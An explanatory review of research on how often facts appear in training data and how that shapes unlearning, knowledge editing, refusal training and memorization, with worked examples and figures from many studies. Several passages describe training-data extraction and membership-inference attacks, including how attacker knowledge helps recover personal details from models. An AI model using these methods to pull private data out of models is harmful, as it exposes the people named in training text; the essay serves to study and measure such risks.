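# How the Frequency of Knowledge in Training Data Affects Safety Interventions on Language Models

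## What counts as rare knowledge, and what the interventions do to a model

A large language model learns facts from training text in which some facts appear millions of times and others only once or twice. Several safety methods limit, remove, change or draw out what a model knows, for example by filtering the training data, deleting knowledge after training, replacing outdated facts, or training the model to refuse. How well these methods work on a fact may depend on how often it appears in the training data.

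*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) contrasts the fact that Montreal is a city in Canada with the phone number of the paper's first author. Most methods for removing knowledge treat the two as the same kind of target, though it is not obvious why they should. Web pages state the Montreal fact in thousands of wordings, and many other facts connect to it. The phone number may appear on only one page, in one form. That could make it easier to remove, since the model has learned it only weakly. It could also make removal harder to check, since a model may hold the number and still fail to produce it when asked. In the paper's experiments, the frequent facts were harder to remove, but many studies on the subject use facts that are much more like the Montreal fact than the phone number.

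### How a model comes to hold a fact

In pretraining, a model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. The model learns a fact through many of these adjustments.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose developer, Ai2, publishes its training data, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In the main runs, each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each appearance raised the probability of the right words almost at once, and the gain then faded as training continued on other text. If a fact reappears soon enough, the gains accumulate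 until the model can state it. Chang and colleagues suggest that if a fact appears too rarely, each gain fades before the next one, so the model never becomes able to state the fact, however long training lasts. Identical copies produced a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but that gain faded faster, and by the end of the run both had reached a similar level.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen examples, and it adjusts the model in the same way. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared two ways of teaching a fact during fine-tuning: repeating one sentence, or mixing restatements, questions and implications. Models that saw only the repeated sentence often gave roughly correct answers that failed strict marking, so their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking. Under strict marking, they also did worse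 than the other models on questions that required them to apply the fact. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of finished models on updated documents. It found that how often an entity (a named person, place or thing) appeared in the original data best predicted whether the model ever learned the new information.

The exposure count of a text or fact is the number of times it appears in a model's training data. These counts are extremely uneven because people write about the same few subjects over and over and copy one another. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that even among the names of 215 countries and territories, a handful appear very frequently in OLMo-2's data and the vast majority far less often. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025)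 searched Dolma, the corpus used to train earlier OLMo models, for entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. About two-thirds of the entities with English names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

In a different crawl of the web, mostly the same facts would be rare. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to a set of trivia questions in five separately collected corpora. The rank correlations between corpora ran from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. A fact that is rare in one of these corpora is therefore generally rare in the others.

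### Ways of measuring rarity

Rare knowledge, or long-tail knowledge, means facts with a low exposure count, which together make up a large share of all facts. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) notes that the literature has no agreed definition and that researchers measure rarity in at least five ways.

The most literal way to measure how often knowledge appears in training data is to count identical copies of a passage. This suits material that spreads by copying, such as software licences or leaked passwords, and *Scrub It Out!* (2025) used such counts when it removed sensitive strings from a code model. The method misses repetitions of a fact that different authors put in different words.

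Researchers who study factual knowledge usually count co-occurrence, meaning how often the subject and the answer appear together. For the question of where Dante was born, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Krishnan and colleagues required the two names to appear within 200 tokens of each other, and Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, required them to appear in the same sentence. All three counts are estimates of how often the text states the fact, and they tend to be too high. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of their matches, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that this kind of overcounting may explain why facts seem to need more exposures in natural text than in controlled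 experiments.

Counts can also be too low. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LMEnt* that a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that say "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city. On their annotated copy of Wikipedia, the precision of plain string search fell as low as 27% as it retrieved more passages. Still, counting how often two entities appear together is better than counting the subject alone. Kandpal and colleagues found that single-entity counts no longer tracked accuracy at all for questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times, which are the questions that test the rare facts at issue here.

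Most developers do not publish their training data, so many studies estimate exposure counts with a popularity proxy, usually Wikipedia page views. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views with actual exposure counts in 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo data. The average rank correlation was 0.755 across 2,000 entities, but 0.101 among the least-mentioned half.

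The sample joined the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type and left out the middle, which inflates the overall correlation. Correlations also tend to shrink within a narrow range, such as either half of this sample. But the most-mentioned half alone still reached 0.408, so page views do seem to lose most of their value as a measure of frequency among the least-mentioned entities. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result, a correlation of 0.814 between popularity and corpus frequency for 525 concepts. However, one of its three least popular concepts is the video game *Dark Souls*, which is far less obscure than a private person's phone number.

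Another proxy is the number of links in a fact graph, a network in which entities are points and facts are the lines between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, rate a fact as popular when many other facts share its answer. Across 35,868 entities, this score had a rank correlation of 0.31 with frequency in a sample of Wikipedia text and 0.24 with page views. ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, had at least 15 links in the graph but only one mention in the sample of about 100 million tokens. That is so few that I suspect the name matching missed some mentions. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) treats page views, links and the number of two-step paths between subject and answer as three aspects of popularity.

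Atypicality measures how much a training example differs from most others, regardless of how often the data repeats it. A page of random-looking account numbers is atypical even if it appears on a thousand sites. An ordinary biographical sentence about an unknown person is typical because it resembles many other sentences, even if it appears only once.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Marta Velin is a famous singer, but only three web pages mention her name together with the hamlet where she was born. Someone leaked her home address in a long list, and 4,000 spam pages copied the list word for word.

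| Measure | Her birthplace | Her home address |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of a passage that states it | 1 | 4,000 |
| Documents that mention both her and the answer | 3 | 4,000 |
| Yearly views of her Wikipedia article | 2 million | 2 million |
| Facts in the graph that point to the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Resemblance to other training text | High: an ordinary biographical sentence | Low: a bare list of names and streets |

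Both facts are popular when measured by page views and rare when measured by the fact graph. The private fact is the more common of the two when measured by copies or co-occurrence. Velin could conclude very little about her address from a study that sorted facts by page views.

Studies that use the same measure may still set different thresholds for rarity. He and colleagues call an entity low-frequency below 1,000 mentions in their most extreme comparison. Krishnan and colleagues' low-count group of capital cities has a median of 4,897 co-occurrences and includes Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba, with 44,341, whereas their low-count books have between 101 and 152. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents a dataset of "less prominent" facts whose topics include the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. These choices are sensible for comparing more and less famous facts, but none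 is close to the rarity of a number that appears on one page.

### What each intervention does

Deduplication and filtering act on the data before training. Deduplication removes repeated copies, so a passage that appeared a thousand times appears only once. Filtering removes whole documents, usually because they cover a subject the developer doesn't want the model to learn.

Unlearning modifies a trained model to remove specific knowledge or the influence of specific data. The researcher supplies a forget set, which contains the facts or texts to remove, and usually a retain set, which contains those to keep. Typical methods train the model away from the correct answers in the forget set while continuing to train it on the retain set. Collateral damage is the loss of any knowledge outside the forget set.

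Knowledge editing makes a small, targeted change to a model to replace one stored fact with another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of changing the capital of France from Paris to Lyon, which is deliberately false so that the effect is easy to detect. The practical use of editing is to correct outdated facts.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain questions or to answer "I don't know". It targets the model's replies and may leave its knowledge of the underlying facts intact.

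Elicitation, by contrast, tries to get a model to show knowledge or ability that it has but does not display by default. Testers reword the question, add worked examples to the prompt, or fine-tune the model briefly. This can succeed because a model may have encoded a fact (held it in some usable form) without being able to recall it (state it when asked). Badhe and colleagues describe one way this happens with rare facts. Common methods of generating text discard improbable next words, and the correct word for a rare fact is often among them.

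The same gap affects how researchers score removal. Many experiments use ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. If the correct answer is "Oranjestad" and the model replies "I don't know", the score is 0. This shows that the model did not give the answer to this question, but it might still give it in response to a different one.

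### Deleting a record and deleting a fact

"Removing" knowledge can mean two things. A person who asks a company to erase her data may want to remove the influence of a particular record, and the natural test is to compare the model with one that never trained on that record. A developer worried about weapons wants to remove a fact regardless of where the model learned it, so the removal fails if the model can still supply the fact in any way.

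Deleting one record of a common fact does not remove the fact from the model. Suppose a developer deletes one web page that places Montreal in Canada and retrains the model from scratch. The page no longer has any influence, but the new model will still answer correctly when asked where Montreal is. Deleting the fact would mean finding every page that states or implies it. Kandpal and colleagues grouped trivia questions by how many documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, took 100 questions from each group, and removed all of those documents, which made up about 30% of the corpus. A model trained on the rest did much worse on questions that had once had many documents. The original model had already done poorly on questions with few documents, so accuracy on those had little room to fall.

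When only one record states a fact, deleting that record is nearly the same as deleting the fact. This is one reason to expect removal to be simpler for rare knowledge, provided that the forget set matches what the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines mismatches in both directions. A forget set that is too narrow leaves memorized material behind. One that includes data the model was never trained on contributes little to the forgetting and causes most of the damage to the knowledge that should survive. Mismatches seem most likely for rare facts, since it is hard to know in advance which of them a model has learned.

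Researchers often assume that personal data and hazardous specialist knowledge are rare, but this needs testing in both cases. They reason that few pages carry a private person's details and that technical literature makes up a small part of web text. Badhe and colleagues list specialist domains among their four main kinds of long-tail knowledge. However, a leaked address can spread to thousands of pages, as Velin's did, and a dangerous laboratory method may rest on steps that every textbook in the field repeats. Specialist fields also contain common facts. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) counts a biomedical fact as long-tail only if fewer than a set number of documents mention both its subject and its object, and plenty of biomedical facts don't meet that condition. Finding out what is rare for a given model requires counts from its training data, which only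 the developer can make for most commercial models.

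## Theory: why models store rare examples and how many exposures a fact needs

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a learner that ignores everything it has seen only once will make more mistakes on new data. This gives a statistical reason to store even a text that appears once among trillions of words, though storing it uses up room and a model seems to have little to learn from it. The argument is about classifiers, which assign labels such as "bird" to images. A classifier has memorized a training example if it labels the example correctly only because that example was in its training data.

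### The long-tail argument

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many small groups. For instance, photographs of birds can be divided by species, and those of each species into close-ups, shots of birds in flight and so on. The learning algorithm has no advance information about how common each group is, and it may be unable to label examples from a group reliably until it has trained on one of them.

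In a training set of n examples, many groups will have exactly one member. Some of these lone examples come from uncommon groups that each make up about 1/n of all data. Memorizing them helps, because the model is likely to see more members of those groups later. Others come from outlier groups so rare that the model will probably never see them again. The model can't tell from a single example which kind of group it came from, so it can benefit from memorizing the uncommon groups only if it memorizes the outliers too.

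In a numerical example adapted from Feldman, the data contains 500 uncommon groups, each making up one-thousandth of it, and 500,000 outlier groups, each making up one-millionth. Every group has a yes-or-no label that a learner can't infer from the other groups. In a training set of 1,000 examples, about 184 uncommon groups and about 500 outlier groups will appear exactly once. A learner that memorizes everything it has seen, and guesses on the rest, gets about 34% of new examples wrong. If it also guesses on the 684 groups it has seen once, its error rises to about 43%. Almost all of the increase comes from the 184 uncommon groups. Memorizing the 500 outliers lowers the error by only 0.025 percentage points, but the learner can't tell which of the 684 groups are outliers.

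Feldman's general result has this form:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of a group that has appeared once. It equals E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹], where α is a group's frequency and E is an average over groups. In the example above it is about 0.27/n. Feldman also calculates results for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples appear once. If a learner fails to fit them, its error rises about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

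The result requires groups with frequencies near 1/n to make up a substantial share of the data. Feldman proves that if every group were either very common or a one-in-a-million outlier, ignoring the examples that appear only once would barely reduce accuracy, even if there were many of them. Memorizing one example must also improve the learner's predictions for the rest of its group.

Some evidence comes from differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the model. Feldman cites image classifiers that scored 82.7% with this protection and 92.8% without it on one dataset. He also cites work that found that the images classifiers trained with it get wrong are mostly outliers or unusual examples.

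It is less clear how well the argument applies to language models. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) argues that it does apply, because text also forms clusters of similar passages, many of them rare. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. A private phone number looks more like an outlier than a member of an uncommon group, because knowing it helps predict almost no other text. On Feldman's account, a model would store it only because training can't separate it from useful rare examples.

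### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's definition of memorization to text. The counterfactual memorization of a document x is the difference between how well models predict it when they have trained on it and how well they predict it when they haven't:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

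S is a random subset of the training documents, A(S) is a model trained on that subset, and M is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models were therefore trained on any given document, and roughly 300 were not.

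Suppose a passage appears in only one document. Models that trained on that document might predict 90% of the passage's tokens and other models 40%, for a score of 0.5, the difference between the two. If a thousand documents contain the passage, a model that lacks one of them will still have trained on about 250 others. Both groups of models will then average about 90%, so the score will be close to zero even though every model can recite the passage. Among about 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near-duplicates. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65, while a boilerplate report on stock options scored 0.04.

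A low score can also mean that no model learned the text. Some badly formatted and foreign-language documents scored low because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them. The models also went through their data 60 times, so even a document without duplicates had 60 exposures. Scores rose during training, so a text that a large model trains on only once might score much lower. Experiments that insert text into the training data a known number of times measure that growth more directly.

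### The seen-once bound

Feldman's argument is about what a model gains by storing rare examples, while *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) is about errors a model can't avoid. It considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala prove that, under certain conditions, the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data sets a lower bound on how often a model produces falsehoods.

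The proof uses the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. This estimate is the share of observations in a sample that appear exactly once. The reasoning is that if we set aside one observation and treat it as the next one, it will be new only if it appears nowhere else in the sample.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million concern 5 million well-known people, with 16 statements each, and 20 million concern people who appear once each. The singleton rate is 20%, so about one in five further statements would concern somebody who isn't in the corpus. For those people the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For birthdays,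 their bound is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements, and it holds with at least 99% probability. With 100 million statements, the second and third terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a floor of about 18% minus δ. With 10,000 statements, the third term alone is about 90 percentage points and the bound is empty.

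The singleton rate is a share of statements, so it is 20% in the example even though 80% of the people appear only once. The unavoidable errors concern people the model has never seen. A model that remembered all 25 million birthdays and guessed for everyone else would still err about 20% of the time. So the bound gives no reason to think that a model stores a fact badly after seeing it once.

δ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities differ from how often things occur in real text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because a miscalibrated model could usually fit its data better by rescaling its probabilities. The floor therefore applies to base models, which have had only pretraining. Refusal training can take a model below the floor but makes it less calibrated.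 In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that falsehoods rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and halved the falsehoods in some cases.

### Storage at 100 and 1,000 exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies to measure how many exposures a model needs to store a fact. Each person had a handful of attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, which together contained about 47.6 bits of information. Each appearance of a fact counted as one exposure, whatever the wording, and most of the data had dozens of sentence templates for each attribute.

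Models could store about 2 bits per parameter (adjustable weight) when each fact had 1,000 exposures, and about 1 bit at 100 exposures. A model with 100 million parameters could thus store the facts about roughly 4 million of these people at 1,000 exposures and 2 million at 100. These figures describe how much a full model can hold when all its facts are equally frequent, not the probability that it has learned a particular fact.

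Rarity reduced storage much more when the training data also contained junk text. Allen-Zhu and Li added junk until it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. At 100 exposures, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. At 1,000 exposures it was still only about 0.8, less than at 100 exposures without junk. Real web text is closer to this mixed condition. Putting a marker such as a website's name in front of the useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold, so where a rare fact appears may matter as well as how often. Architecture also mattered more for rare facts. The architectures performed about equally at 1,000 exposures, but at 100, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral.

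Other experiments give broadly similar figures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* inserted invented facts into the pretraining data of 360-million-parameter models, and accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off around 1,000. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) put total capacity higher, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, but measured it on random data with no facts to extract. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines model size and topic frequency in one formula for recall, which fits the finding that both affect what a model can store.

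Varying the wording of facts had little effect on how much the models stored, but a large effect on whether they could use it. Allen-Zhu and Li report that models trained on a single fixed biography per person could memorize it word for word yet answer almost no questions about it, even after fine-tuning on questions and answers about other people. The same is usually true of facts that appear on only one web page.

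### Frequency and the form of storage

Frequency is also related to how a model represents a fact. A model represents each word as an activation vector, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. For some relations, one formula, o ≈ Ws + b, turns the vector s for any subject into the vector o for the right answer. The same matrix W and constant b might take Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for such linear representations in about two dozen relations. They tested each one by altering a subject's vector to see whether the model would switch to another subject's answer, for example by saying that Miles Davis plays the guitar.

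These switches worked more than 90% of the time on average once a relation's subjects and answers had appeared together often enough. That took an average of about 1,000 appearances per pair for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made no difference whether the pairs reached that count early or late in training.

The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't show that an individual fact needs 1,000 appearances. Recall also doesn't require a linear representation. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the switches worked only 44% of the time for this relation. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when its prompt included a few examples.

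Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate frequencies from these representations, which would help with models whose training data is secret. Their estimates of how often an answer appeared in GPT-J's data were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for guessing the average. The method did little better than guessing the average at estimating how often a subject and its answer appeared together, which is the more useful count for rare facts.

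### What follows for removal and editing

Applying this work to unlearning requires extrapolation, because none of it is a theory of unlearning. Feldman's argument suggests that deleting an outlier, such as a private phone number, should cause very little collateral damage, but that deleting the only training example of an uncommon group should make the model worse on the rest of that group. A retain set would probably miss this damage, because it is unlikely to contain another member of such a small group.

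Counterfactual memorization indicates how much a model should change when a developer deletes a record. If the score is near zero because the data contains many copies of the same information, as with a single page about Montreal, there is almost nothing to unlearn. A high score means the model should change a lot, but it doesn't show how easily gradient ascent or any other method can produce that change. Experiments with known exposure counts are needed to determine whether a model's confidence in common facts makes them harder to remove.

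The seen-once bound implies that a calibrated model that no longer stores a person's birthday will guess another date. A test that checks only whether the correct date is gone would count this as a success, even though the model now makes false statements about a real person. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the fact was removed, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models could store biographies without being able to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test how well stored facts survive further training, so the capacity figures from the same experiments are not direct evidence that rare facts are fragile.

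Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that common facts are easier to edit, since switching a model's answers worked best in frequent relations. This is only indirect evidence about knowledge editing, because the switches changed activations during a single run and not the weights. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* did change the weights. Its models made small, brief gains on updated facts about rare entities and never learned some of those facts. They did better on common entities at first, but then lost much of that gain.

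Real corpora break several of the assumptions behind these predictions. Kalai and colleagues assume each fact can be written in only one way. A researcher who applied their bound by counting sentences would treat ten paraphrases of one birthday as ten facts seen once. Deduplication causes a related problem because the Good-Turing estimate needs independent observations, which a corpus stripped of repeats no longer provides. Zhang and colleagues count only texts with similar wording as duplicates, and leave the effect of paraphrases to future work.

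Links between facts are harder to deal with. Kalai and Vempala assume that a model can't infer unseen facts from those it has seen, and they acknowledge that predictable patterns would reduce the errors. Allen-Zhu and Li chose nearly all of each person's attributes independently. In real text, facts support one another, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. Removing one fact may therefore damage others, and the model may be able to reconstruct the removed fact from those that remain. If a developer deletes all three pages that give Marta Velin's birthplace but keeps an interview about her childhood at the village school, a retrained model may still be able to name her birthplace.

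## Memorization experiments that plant text a known number of times

The theory explains why a model might store rare text, but not how many copies the training data must contain before the model can reproduce it. An early estimate came from OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. Its training data included a page of links to Reddit discussions that happened to repeat some links many times. In 2020, researchers gave GPT-2 the start of such a link and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link that appeared at least 33 times, but none of the links they listed with 17 copies or fewer. The smallest version, with 117 million parameters, produced none at all. All the copies were on one page, so GPT-2 was probably trained on them close together, which may have made them easier to memorize than copies scattered across the web.

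### Extraction from natural copies

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, ran a much larger test on GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. GPT-Neo's training corpus, the Pile, is public, so they could count exact copies of each passage. They grouped passages by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and gave the models the beginning of each passage. A passage was extractable if the model produced its last 50 tokens exactly. This tests verbatim memorization, a model's ability to reproduce a training text word for word from its beginning.

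The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies. Beyond that, each doubling of the number of copies added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of passages completed. At 100 copies, the model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of passages when given 150 tokens of context. A tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points. Lengthening the context from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share of test passages that the 6-billion-parameter model completed from 33% to 65%.

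These curves reflect both repetition and the kind of text people tend to copy. Heavily copied text includes licences, code and other material that is easy to predict. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test on T5, another family of models, passages with 138 to 158 copies were more memorized than passages with 159 to 196, because the first group was mostly blank space. GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus, completed about 6% of the GPT-Neo test passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

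Newer experiments avoid this problem by planting texts in the training data and choosing at random how many copies each one gets. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the number of copies. Comparing the planted texts with texts assigned zero copies also gives an estimate of counterfactual memorization without retraining hundreds of models.

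### The Hubble models

The largest public set of such models comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). Its eight core models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. Each combination of sizes has a standard model and a "perturbed" model whose training data includes the planted texts. Wei and colleagues first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted texts, then inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

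The planted texts represent three kinds of risk. For copyright, Wei and colleagues used passages from popular and obscure books, recent Wikipedia articles, and one sentence from each pair in a large set of paraphrases. For privacy, they used invented biographies, court records that describe real applicants, and chat logs. To study leaked test questions, they planted items from standard benchmarks such as MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and from two newer tests.

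Wei and colleagues call their main result dilution. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly every task when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. They conclude that the risk depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. The experiment clearly shows that the number of copies alone doesn't determine memorization, but it is weaker evidence that the ratio does. The longer run also had about five times as many training steps, so 16 copies were about 15,000 steps apart on average instead of 3,000. Chang and colleagues found that the gain from each exposure fades while a model trains on other text, so the longer gaps could explain the result.

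Six further runs of the smaller model tested timing by planting the texts only in one half or one quarter of training, with the corpus kept at 100 billion tokens. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that had seen them throughout training. Neither the number of copies nor their share of the corpus can explain this difference.

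The number of copies needed for a text to count as "memorized" also depends on the test. One sensitive test is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text. The table gives results for the perturbed model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the test separates planted texts from withheld ones perfectly.

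| Copies | Passages from obscure books | Invented biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best of the four methods Wei and colleagues tried raised single-copy scores only to between 0.55 and 0.58. Exact reproduction is a less sensitive measure. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus predicted Wikipedia passages measurably better at 4 copies, but a difference in word-for-word reproduction appeared only at 16.

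In the biography experiments, extraction depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. After 16 copies, an attacker who had most of a person's biography could get a missing detail almost every time, while an attacker who had only the name did much worse on the same model. Results for some details, such as email addresses and occupations, also differed from results for others, so a model can memorize one fact in a document but not another.

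Models trained on paraphrased biographies could also supply the personal details. At high numbers of copies, the larger paraphrase model beat the original model when the prompt contained only a name. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording makes stored facts easier to use. After 64 copies of the chat logs, the 8-billion-parameter model could match a description of a person to the right username among ten candidates 34% of the time, although the logs never included the description. Its accuracy was close to chance when it had to match a username to a description.

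### Canaries that appear once

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments inside a single training run. Their main model has 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 1.8%. Combining experiments saves money, but one might affect the result of another. They found no sign of this in short trial runs, though the trial method didn't suit the experiment on verbatim text described below.

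One of the ten planted canaries, which are artificial texts added to training data to measure memorization. Bordt and Pawelczyk added a canary of 1, 8 or 32 tokens to the end of ordinary conversations and repeated each conversation 1, 4 or 16 times. The canaries consisted of rare tokens, tokens to which the model assigned low probability, or random tokens. Rare tokens leaked most, with some leakage even at one and four copies. For a single rare token, the measured leakage doubled between one copy and 16. The other kinds leaked substantially only at 16 copies.

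Ordinary conversations without a canary gave no signal after one exposure. A different marker, which adds random noise to the numbers that represent a text inside the model, was easier to detect than a rare token after one exposure. How unusual a text is therefore seems to matter most when there are few copies. The average result for ordinary text seen once may understate the risk for an unusual record.

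Learning a fact well enough to answer questions about it took far more text. In another of the ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk rewrote four invented passages thousands of times. An algorithm adjusted the number of rewrites during training to keep the model's knowledge rising steadily. It used about 6.5 million tokens per passage, and the finished model answered 25% of the questions correctly. Fewer tokens might have been enough, since the algorithm aimed for slow, steady learning and the machine-written paraphrases may have been less informative than natural text.

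### Completing text that was never in the data

Language models can complete a long passage word for word even if that exact passage was not in their training data, contrary to a common argument. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found 50-token sequences that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. When they also deleted text that only partly matched, the share fell to about 1%.

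Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with 1,000 sequences and exact deletion, and their model still completed 74.4% of the deleted sequences. Many of the passages that the original model had memorized were software licences or standard web text, such as an advertisement for a genealogy site in which only the surname changes from page to page. Deleting one version leaves many others that are almost the same. Liu and colleagues found other causes, including short overlapping fragments and simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without memorizing anything.

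Liu and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately by fine-tuning models on specially constructed data, such as short overlapping fragments, until the models could complete six chosen texts. None of the six was in the data under the usual definition, which is based on shared strings above a certain length.

A model's ability to complete a long, unpredictable text is good evidence that the content reached it in some form, but doesn't show that a particular record did. For example, a model may have learned a standard privacy notice from any of a thousand websites. If it recites a private person's random account number, it almost certainly didn't guess the number, but it might have learned it from a page other than the one under investigation.

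The same experiments show that records are hard to remove from a model. Liu and colleagues retrained models without the deleted sequences, but users could still have obtained about 40% of those sequences. Removing the text itself requires a forget set much broader than the exact copies.

### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates also affect exposure counts. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy adds to memorization. They continued training four existing models on data containing 100-token canaries and altered versions of them, then ran membership inference on the originals. They worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same score, so a value of 0.6 means that an altered copy adds 60% as much memorization as an exact one.

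An altered copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was worth at least 0.60 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced was still worth between 0.13 and 0.19. When Shilov and colleagues inserted one random token after every 20 tokens of the canary, the copy was worth 0.83. The same 20-token pieces scattered separately through the data were worth 0.48, so the model had learned to connect the pieces across the inserted tokens.

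This memory depended mainly on shared words. Replacements that kept the meaning helped only slightly more than replacements that didn't, and paraphrases helped mostly to the extent that they reused the original wording. This is compatible with the strong results for paraphrased biographies in *Hubble*, because Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model recognizes a particular string, while Wei and colleagues tested whether it can supply a fact.

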